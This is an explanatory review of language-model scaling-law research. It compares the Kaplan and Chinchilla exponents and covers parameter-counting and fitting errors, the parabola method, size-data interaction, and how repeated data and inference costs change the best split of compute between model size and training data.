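Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier result and then corrected the set-up step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 900 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used two text datasets: OpenWebText2, which resembles the data Kaplan and colleagues used, and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages. At each of 12 budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the results.

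| Set-up | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last-layer compute counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned instead, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

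The largest correction is to count the last layer, a matrix that turns the model's internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both the parameter count and the compute, although it takes as many operations per parameter as any other matrix. Leaving it out removes 94% of the parameter count in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained and 8% in the largest.

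This kind of error raises the exponent. Suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the smaller model's parameters and operations but only 10% of the larger model's, model size appears to grow 90-fold and compute 900-fold, which gives an apparent exponent of 0.66.

The next correction concerns warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At low budgets, the best number of tokens for a small model was often close to or below that figure, so the model spent most of its run warming up and needed extra text to finish. At higher budgets this problem disappeared, so the best number of tokens grew only slowly with the budget, and most of the extra compute went to larger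 models. Porian and colleagues instead made the warm-up last as many tokens as the model has parameters.

They then tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation by giving each run a learning-rate schedule that ended with its last token. The exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final set-up used no learning-rate decay and still gave an exponent of about 0.5. Decay lowered the loss, and by more at higher compute, so it is worth using even though it has little effect on the best split.

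The remaining gap came from settings that suited large models better than small ones. With half a million tokens in every update, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues ran 642 further trials to find the best learning rate, batch size and averaging period for the Adam optimizer at several model sizes. The best batch size grew from about 40,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. With these settings, their fitted law predicted an optimal model size for Chinchilla's budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

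All three flaws either understated the compute small models used or made those models look worse than they were, and their effects shrink as models grow. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the lowest budgets but hardly changed it at the highest. An error at one end of the range changes the slope of a fitted power law, so extrapolating the fit carries the error to sizes where its causes no longer matter. Here, errors from models with a few million parameters affected advice about models with hundreds of billions.

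Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which might have biased the results towards that ratio. They estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would have changed the exponent by less than 0.032, in the direction away from the value that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

### Why Kaplan's exponent appears as both 0.73 and 0.88

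"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" contains two fits for the best size. The compute that the runs actually used gives an exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew, however, that a batch of half a million tokens wasted compute on models with a high loss, so they estimated how much each run would have needed with much smaller batches:

**C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)**

B is the batch size used and B_crit is the critical batch size, which rises as the loss falls. Their formula divides the compute by about 2.9 at a loss of 4 nats but by only 1.2 at a loss of 2.5. Small models have higher losses, so their compute shrinks more than that of large models. This spreads the same range of model sizes over a wider range of compute, which lowers the exponent to 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues used this adjusted exponent in their advice, and most later papers quote it.

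Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88, which is why the first row of their table is so high. They also checked the adjusted figure by combining their tuned settings with the long warm-up and the incomplete count, which gave an exponent of 0.72. Tuning alone therefore lowered the exponent by about 0.12, close to the 0.11 reduction from tuning after the other corrections, so it seems to matter little when tuning is applied.

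Hoffmann and colleagues' equation has no term for batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds one by splitting the training tokens into the number of updates and the number of tokens per update, and its fitted law correctly describes how the best batch size grows.

### Leaving out the embedding parameters

Pearce and Song used mainly algebra to examine what Hoffmann and colleagues would have found if they had left out embedding parameters and studied only small models.

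In a transformer of fixed proportions, the parameters outside the embedding table grow with the cube of the width, while the table grows only in proportion to the width. The total is therefore roughly

**N_total = N + ω N^(1/3)**

where N excludes embeddings and ω is a constant. Pearce and Song estimated ω at about 47,500 from the shapes of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. Embeddings then make up about 83% of the total when N is 1 million, half of it at about 10 million and 4% or 5% of it at 1 billion.

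Pearce and Song substituted this expression into the fitted loss equation and found the best N at each level of non-embedding compute. The relationship between the two is not a power law. With the constants from Epoch AI's refit, the local exponent is about 0.76 for very small models, rises a little as the embedding share shrinks, and then falls to 0.51 for very large ones. They also simulated training curves for 20 models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had covered, and fitted a single power law to them. Its exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the simulated data came from an equation whose true exponent is about 0.5.

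A small experiment supported the calculation. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters on text from books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74 from the same runs. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect. When they replaced a single schedule per model with one for each training length, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

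The same reasoning helps explain a second discrepancy, over how fast the loss falls as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes this loss exponent from the exponent for the best model size, which is easily confused with it. Kaplan and colleagues reported a loss exponent of 0.057 for unadjusted compute, while the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues implies 0.155. They differ partly because 0.057 describes the total loss and 0.155 only the part above the floor. If the part above the floor falls as C^−0.155, the total loss falls roughly as C^−0.07 when it is at 3 nats, and only as C^−0.02 when it is at 1.94 nats. Pearce and Song fitted a law without a floor to their simulated small models and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, reasonably close to Kaplan's 0.057.

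### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Porian and colleagues identify the omission of the last layer's compute as the largest single cause of the gap, while Pearce and Song identify the omission of embedding parameters. For many models these are the same correction, because designers often use one matrix as both the embedding table and the last layer. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan and colleagues did so. Including that matrix adds the same number, width times vocabulary, in either case. Both papers also find that learning-rate decay explains little or none of the gap.

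The two studies disagree about how much remains to be explained after correcting the count. Pearce and Song set out to explain an exponent of 0.73, and correcting the count alone brings it close to 0.50. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, and after the same kind of correction they still had to explain the drop from 0.70 to 0.50. Part of this difference comes from the starting points, because the 0.73 figure was already adjusted for the oversized batches. But the studies do disagree about warm-up. Porian and colleagues found that shortening it lowered the exponent by about 0.1, while Pearce and Song did not identify it as a cause.

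Porian and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence about what happened in 2020 because they recreated the earlier set-up at roughly its original scale, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiment. Pearce and Song's simulation assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation is correct, so it shows that the incomplete count could have produced an exponent near 0.73, but not that it was the only cause. The original runs also had the long warm-up, which should have pushed the exponent higher still, so the simulation's close match to the 2020 result may be partly luck. Pearce and Song describe the two sets of findings as complementary and their own as the main, "first-order" reason for the different answers.

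Later studies confirm that the exponent for small models depends on which parameters are counted. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which examines networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, gets three exponents from one set of runs: 0.75 without embeddings, 0.62 counting the parameters used in matrix multiplications, and 0.56 counting all parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small two-layer transformers give a nearly equal split between parameters and data with embeddings counted, and a parameter exponent of 0.74 without them. However, the matching exponent for data is 0.39, and the two add up to 1.13 instead of the 1 implied by C = 6ND, so these fits are rough.

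Researchers therefore have to convert an older law before comparing it with a newer one, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) does with Pearce and Song's formula. Pearce and Song recommend that future studies count all parameters and include a floor in the equation for loss.

*Predictable Scale* (2025) supports a different way of counting parameters. It compares loss equations fitted with and without embedding parameters. Both predict about equally well near the runs used for fitting, but the equation without embeddings extrapolates better to larger models. A study can reasonably exclude the embedding table when predicting loss, as long as it includes the last layer when counting operations.

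## How well the fitted loss equations predict

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted equation recommended smaller models than their other two methods did. They attributed this to the best model size growing more slowly at high compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the difference arose because the fitting software had stopped too early. Later re-analyses raised doubts about the parameter counts, the parabola method and the form of the equation.

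### Refitting the 2022 equation

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI extracted data from a published chart in which each point's position showed a model's size and training compute, and its colour showed the loss. They read the positions from the chart's image file and converted the colours to losses, to within about 0.01 nats. This recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and refitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the other 240.

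| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of the corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for the best model size, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Most of the poor fit came from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, and because D is so large, this change raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the 2022 fitting code, which averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. This made the values so small that the search stopped before it reached the best fit.

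The early stop also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting the equation to many random resamples of the runs. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the results hardly varied, and the exponent for model size appeared to lie between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an interval about 50 times as wide, and estimated that one as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs.

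With the corrected constants, the equation agrees with the other two methods. It gives a best size of 73 billion parameters for Chinchilla's compute budget, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion, while the unrounded original constants give 41 billion. With unrounded constants, the correction also lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss, the amount by which its loss could still fall, from 0.23 nats to 0.16. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 times as much compute instead of 90.

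The corrected constants are still imprecise. The standard error of B is more than half of B, and restoring the five excluded runs raises β to 0.45 and E to 1.89. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with their fit. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that range corresponds to models with about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

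### Errors in the parameter counts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model sizes listed in the 2022 Chinchilla paper do not match the listed widths and layer counts. For all 50 models, the standard formula gives a size 3.6% to 15.2% smaller than the listed one. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduces 44 of the 50 sizes, but it is unclear why there would be a fifth.

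Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the equation with each of the three sets of model sizes, and none of the five constants changed significantly. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. It fell by about 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute with the listed sizes, and by about 0.6 with sizes from the standard formula.

They then distorted the sizes on purpose to see what it would take to break the result.

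| Distortion of the parameter counts | Effect on α | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same factor | almost none | shifts by a constant factor at every budget |
| Add or subtract 4 to 40 million parameters | ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 | rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | falls or rises in proportion | falls or rises with compute |
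| Add random noise | falls slightly, becomes uncertain | higher and much less certain |

The second distortion is by far the most realistic, because it has much the same effect as leaving out the embedding table, which the 2020 study did. Subtracting 40 million parameters removes nearly all of the smallest model's 42 million or so, but leaves a model of 16 billion almost unchanged.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on the Chinchilla rule. Their evidence supports this with regard to counting errors. But they used the same reconstructed runs and fitting code as Besiroglu and colleagues and kept the same equation throughout, so their tests could not have detected a fault in the equation.

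### Why parabolas miss the best size

Meta, DeepSeek and many others have used the parabola method, which takes the lowest point of a fitted parabola as the best model size at each budget. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on artificial losses calculated directly from the 2022 equation for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets. The method gave the wrong answer even though the losses had no noise and each range of sizes was centred exactly on the true best size.

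The reason is that the loss curve at a fixed budget is usually lopsided. Let N* be the true best size and x = ln(N/N*). At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If K is their common value, the loss along the curve is

**L = E + K(e^(−αx)/α + e^(βx)/β)**

Expanding the exponentials around x = 0 gives a constant plus

**K[(α + β)x²/2 + (β² − α²)x³/6 + …]**

The first term is a parabola with its vertex at the correct model size. The second term is zero only if α and β are equal. If α is larger, the loss rises faster for a model that is too small than for one that is too large by the same factor. A parabola is symmetric, so the vertex of the best-fitting one shifts towards larger models. If β is larger, the vertex shifts towards smaller models.

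For evenly spaced sizes from N*/k to kN*, the cubic term shifts the vertex by roughly (α − β)(ln k)²/10 in ln N. The shift grows with the range of sizes but does not depend on the budget, so every estimate is off by the same factor. The exponent is therefore correct, but the constant in front of it is wrong. With the 2022 exponents, Czech and colleagues found that the method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and by 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, the errors were 1.7% and 23%.

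In real experiments, the range of sizes is also rarely centred on the best size, because nobody knows the best size in advance. If the range is off-centre by the same factor at every compute budget, the constant is wrong again. If that factor grows with compute, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. Narrowing the range reduces the lopsidedness but makes this problem worse.

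Czech and colleagues estimated the cost of the parabola method's error for Meta's Llama 3, whose largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They extracted the small-scale runs from a chart in Meta's paper and applied both the parabola method and a direct fit of the loss equation. The parabola method gave about 60% more training tokens, and therefore a model about 38% smaller. According to the fitted equation, a better split of compute between model size and data could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute. They estimated the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. This large error in the split wasted little compute because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, as Kaplan and colleagues had also found.

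Unequal exponents explain little of this, because the fitted α and β for Llama 3 differ by only about 3%. When Czech and colleagues simulated such a surface with a narrow, drifting range of sizes, the waste was 0.2%. On the real data, the two methods agreed once the researchers removed off-centre runs and budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, so the layout of the experiment was evidently the main problem. The 60% figure also depends on the direct fit being correct, which it may not be.

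Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole equation, and they found a way to avoid the kind of early stop that spoiled the 2022 fit. When software searches for all five constants at once, changes in A and B barely affect the error, so the search can easily stop before it finds their best values. But for any given α and β, the loss is a linear function of E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three constants exactly. The software then has to search for only the two exponents.

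### Size and data interact

All these corrections assume that the penalties for limited size and limited data are additive. In *Skaling*, Videau and colleagues at Meta tested that assumption without first choosing an equation. If the penalties add, doubling a model's size must lower the loss by the same amount whether it trains on 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. In calculus terms, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D must be zero, whatever the shape of each penalty.

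They estimated this derivative by fitting small polynomial surfaces to neighbouring runs. The estimates were mostly negative across the grid they examined, which noise would not produce. A negative value means that extra parameters help more when there is more text to learn from. The estimates were also nonzero everywhere on the grid, but that alone proves little because an estimate from noisy data is never exactly zero.

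To allow for this, they added one constant, k, to the 2022 equation:

**L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E**

Setting k to 1 recovers the additive form. When k is below 1, the mixed derivative is negative, but adding parameters or data still always lowers the predicted loss. Kaplan and colleagues also used an outer exponent in their joint equation, but they tied it to the exponents inside the bracket.

Videau and colleagues compared the two forms on two grids of runs. The Farseer grid, which *Predictable Scale* introduced, has 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Their own SK-Grid has 134 runs (an appendix lists 125) with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and up to 316 billion tokens. They fitted each form to part of a grid and measured its average error on held-out runs.

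| Held-back runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, with k | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, with k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More training tokens | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Far beyond the range in both | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The extra constant clearly improves moderate extrapolation. The last row is much less conclusive. The fall from 5.17% to 0.70% is based on three runs, and the fall from 2.46% to 2.31%, based on seven, is smaller than the variation between repeated fits.

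These small percentages matter because most of the loss is a floor that scaling cannot reduce. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected 2022 equation implies that lowering the loss by 0.7% takes about 1.7 times as much compute, and lowering it by 2.3% takes nearly seven times as much. A forecast error of 2.3% is therefore about as large as the improvement from a sevenfold increase in compute.

The strength of the interaction varies between datasets. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid, but 0.77 on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, where the new form was slightly worse than the additive one at predicting larger models. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning partly explain this. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli and colleagues did find signs of an interaction in the Chinchilla runs. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size,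 the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the additive form requires a single value. But the separate curves were bound to fit better because they have many more constants.

Equations with more constants do not always predict better. *Predictable Scale* proposed a nine-constant equation in which the data exponent changes with model size, and reported that it extrapolates better than the 2022 equation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reproduced the nine-constant equation's accuracy at high compute. Videau and colleagues found it less accurate than their six-constant equation in most tests, with errors above 4% for longer training, though they acknowledge that the difficulty of fitting it may explain part of the difference.

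The interaction also affects the recommended split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens. On Farseer, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, according to both the new equation and estimates taken directly from the slopes of the loss surface. Under the additive equation, it rises slightly. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thousands of times the compute of any run in the grid, the predicted best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive equation and 20 to 40 under the other methods. On SK-Grid, however, the ratio rises with compute under the new equation, so the direction of the trend depends on the data and the training recipe.

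A developer who always trains at one ratio of data to parameters can skip the joint equation. Videau and colleagues held back the 112 Farseer runs with the most compute and predicted their losses from runs that used less. Fitting a separate power law, with a floor, to each ratio gave an average error of 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for the additive equation and 0.60% for the new equation. Near the best ratio, the separate power laws were the most accurate of the three.

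### Why loss follows a power law

Extrapolation would be safer with a theory of why the loss follows a power law. The usual explanation is that text is full of power laws. Under Zipf's law, for instance, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so a few words are very common and many are rare.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, apply this idea to everything a model could learn. They treat language as a long list of separate patterns, where the pattern of rank r has a frequency proportional to r^(−z), with z above 1. The power laws then follow in three steps:

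1. A model learns common patterns first. If it has learned the first R, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which falls as R^(−(z−1)).
2. A training set of D examples probably includes every pattern with a frequency above about 1/D. R therefore grows as D^(1/z), and the loss falls as D^(−(z−1)/z).
3. If a model with N parameters can store a number of patterns proportional to N^γ, where γ is at most 1, the loss falls as N^(−γ(z−1)).

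If z is 1.5, the data exponent is 1/3, near the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.37. Doubling the data then increases the number of patterns learned by 59% but removes only 21% of the reducible loss, because the new patterns are rare. The weakness is that z is an assumption about unspecified patterns, and choosing z suitably can reproduce any data exponent between 0 and 1.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies instead. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, which states that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the total information in a passage grows in a similar way. If it does, scaling laws for data, parameters and compute follow. Each step needs its own assumptions, and it remains an open question why information in language should grow this way. The theory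 of Cagnetta and colleagues is easier to test because it predicts the data exponent from two measured properties of text, with no adjustable constants.

If power laws in the data were the only cause of the scaling law, removing them should remove it. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this in January 2026. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, with every pair of points equally likely to be linked, and trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on it. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps followed a power law, and the influence of earlier steps decayed exponentially.

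The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fit worse, with an average squared error about 7 times that of the power laws for parameters and 24 times for data. An exponential is the natural alternative because, in Zou and colleagues' theory, the share of patterns still unseen would fall exponentially as the data grew if all patterns were equally common.

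Ordinary sampling error is a reason to expect this for data. When a program estimates the chance of each step by counting how often it occurs, its estimates improve gradually as the counts grow. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the program's excess loss falls as 1/D, which is a power law. Zou and colleagues' theory leaves out this effect because it treats each pattern as either learned or not.

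No such calculation explains the power law for parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to train to a low loss in a fixed number of steps, or that power laws may develop inside the model even when the data has none. They also warn that the parameter law might disappear if models of every size were perfectly tuned.

The structure of language may matter more for the exponents than for the existence of the law. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic sequences:

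| Training sequences | Average exponent for parameters | Average exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Progress with scale slows as the sequences become more like real language. This fits the idea that rare and long-range patterns make language models improve so slowly. The models were tiny, though, and the exponents depended on which runs went into each fit. On real text, changing how the learning rate and initial weights scale with width raised the parameter exponent from about 0.35 to 0.50. An exponent therefore depends on both the text and the training method.

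### Extrapolating beyond the measured runs

None of these theories guarantees that a fitted curve will continue, so confidence in a forecast has to come from the training runs, and it falls as the forecast extends further beyond them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that an error in the exponent adds uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. If β is off by 0.02, its standard error in the corrected Chinchilla fit, the predicted data penalty is off by about 5% after a tenfold extrapolation in data and 15% after a thousandfold one.

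Uncertainty about the loss floor, E, also makes extrapolation less reliable. The original and corrected constants for the 2022 equation come from largely the same runs. At 10²¹ FLOP, inside the measured range, they predict losses of 2.30 and 2.31 nats for the best split of compute between parameters and data. At Chinchilla's budget they predict 1.92 and 1.97, and at 10²⁶ FLOP they predict 1.79 and 1.88. Most of the gap at 10²⁶ FLOP comes from the different values of E.

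More careful fitting cannot fully solve this, because runs with losses still well above the floor provide little information about its value. On the Farseer grid, adding the constant k lowered the fitted floor by more than 90%, almost to zero, and improved the predictions. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from this that text has almost no irreducible loss. A lower floor with a slower decline gives nearly the same losses over the measured range as a higher floor with a faster decline.

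To measure the effect of chance, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the 2022 form to several independent samples of 128 runs each, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther away because the estimated loss floors varied widely. They extrapolated well to models about ten times larger, but only after extensive tuning. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to predict the larger models accurately.

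The assumption made about the loss floor can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize their internal values before each processing step with others that do so afterwards. Normalizing first gave a lower loss at the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the equations predicted that normalizing afterwards would give a lower loss at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed a common floor, the equations predicted that normalizing first would remain better. They could not tell from the runs which assumption was right, so they relied on the comparison near the measured data.

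## Training experiments with repeated data, heavy use, sparse models and low precision

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their equation to dense models trained mostly on fresh text, and their best split between parameters and tokens minimises only training compute. Many developers now repeat text because good text is scarce. A popular model can use more compute answering questions than it used in training, and many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Each of these changes adds a term to the loss equation or to the compute total.

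### Repeated data

Early evidence on repetition was encouraging. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs (passes through the data). They kept the form of the Chinchilla equation but replaced D with a smaller, effective amount of data:

**D′ = U + U R₀ (1 − e^(−R/R₀))**

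U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R₀ is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text and 16 epochs are worth 10.5, but no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text. A similar formula discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the distinct text.

A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, about 20% more compute would close that gap. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that developers with limited text should increase epochs slightly faster than parameters.

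Under their formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice it can raise the loss, as it did in some of their own runs with 44 epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens in full and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U**

The estimated value of P is 0.023 nats. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the penalty is 0.014 nats with four passes over 5 distinct tokens per parameter, but 0.28 nats with 16 passes over 1.25 distinct tokens per parameter. The larger penalty exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

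Lovelace and colleagues fitted the equation to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. It accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four constants accounted for 99%. Its penalty grows as R^1.7, so each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

By this equation, a developer with a fixed supply of text eventually reaches a budget beyond which extra compute should go to a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each equation recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

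| Equation | Parameters | Epochs | Final loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

This reverses the 2023 advice. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla equation, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 runs that made a single pass through the data and so repeated none of it, while refitted constants explained 99%. After the refit, the discount for excess parameters almost disappeared, and the 2023 formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

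The new advice also depends on the training recipe. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, and setting it to ten times the usual strength cut P by about 70%. For 250 million distinct tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recommendation changed from 3 billion parameters and 2 epochs under ordinary weight decay, with a loss of 3.14, to 1 billion parameters and 6 epochs under strong weight decay, with a loss of 3.01. Strong weight decay raised the loss when all the text was fresh, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute.

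Another paper from May 2026, *Practical Scaling Laws*, uses a bounded equation:

**L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ**

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h represent too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. Because h/(1 + h) is always between 0 and 1, the predicted loss stays between E and L₀.

The overfitting term does not depend on the number of passes, because L here is the lowest loss reached during training. Lovelace and colleagues instead used the loss at the end of training. A developer who saves the best version of the model during training wastes compute on excessive repetition but does not end up with a worse model.

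The two papers also optimise different things. Lovelace and colleagues hold the supply of text fixed and increase compute, while the bounded equation includes a price for text and divides a fixed budget between text and compute. In an illustrative calculation, making text a thousand times more expensive relative to compute changes the best plan from 4.4 billion parameters and about 3 epochs to 210 million parameters and 1,250 epochs. The overfitting constants are assumed, so the calculation shows only that more expensive text favours smaller models and more repetition, not by how much.

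Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain why studies have disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. They compared each run on repeated text with a run of the same length on fresh text. Across models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, the extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on R × N/U, the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty. For a fixed number of distinct tokens, U, the penalty is therefore larger for a larger model. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on ordinary web text.

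They also measured how much fresh text would have lowered the loss as much as the repeats did. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. That is between 5 and 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 11 at 300. Their runs used no weight decay, so a better training setup might allow more repetition.

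The loss depends on more than token counts. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole set, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same token counts. Computer code also tolerated less repetition than prose.

### Heavy use

Every token a dense model reads or writes after training takes about 2N operations. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) therefore fix the loss and minimise the compute for training and use together:

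**total compute = 6ND + 2N × (tokens served)**

A model smaller than the usual optimum needs more training compute to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute for each answer. This saving matters more as use grows, so the developer has to estimate demand before training starts.

Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's predicted loss and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. With the published constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats. A model with 20 billion parameters has a model penalty of 0.128 nats, which leaves 0.119 for the data penalty. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.119 gives about 4.3 trillion training tokens. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

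| Parameters | Training tokens | Training, 10²³ FLOP | Serving, 10²³ FLOP | Total, 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| 30 billion | 2.7 trillion | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 20 billion | 4.3 trillion | 5.2 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 16 billion | 6.0 trillion | 5.7 | 3.2 | 8.9 |

The 20-billion-parameter model uses less than half of Chinchilla's total compute. Most of this saving comes from correcting Chinchilla's size, since the published constants imply that the best size for training alone is about 30 billion parameters. Going from 30 billion to 20 billion saves a further 16%. Sardana and colleagues give a similar figure for a smaller case. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens saves 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model instead.

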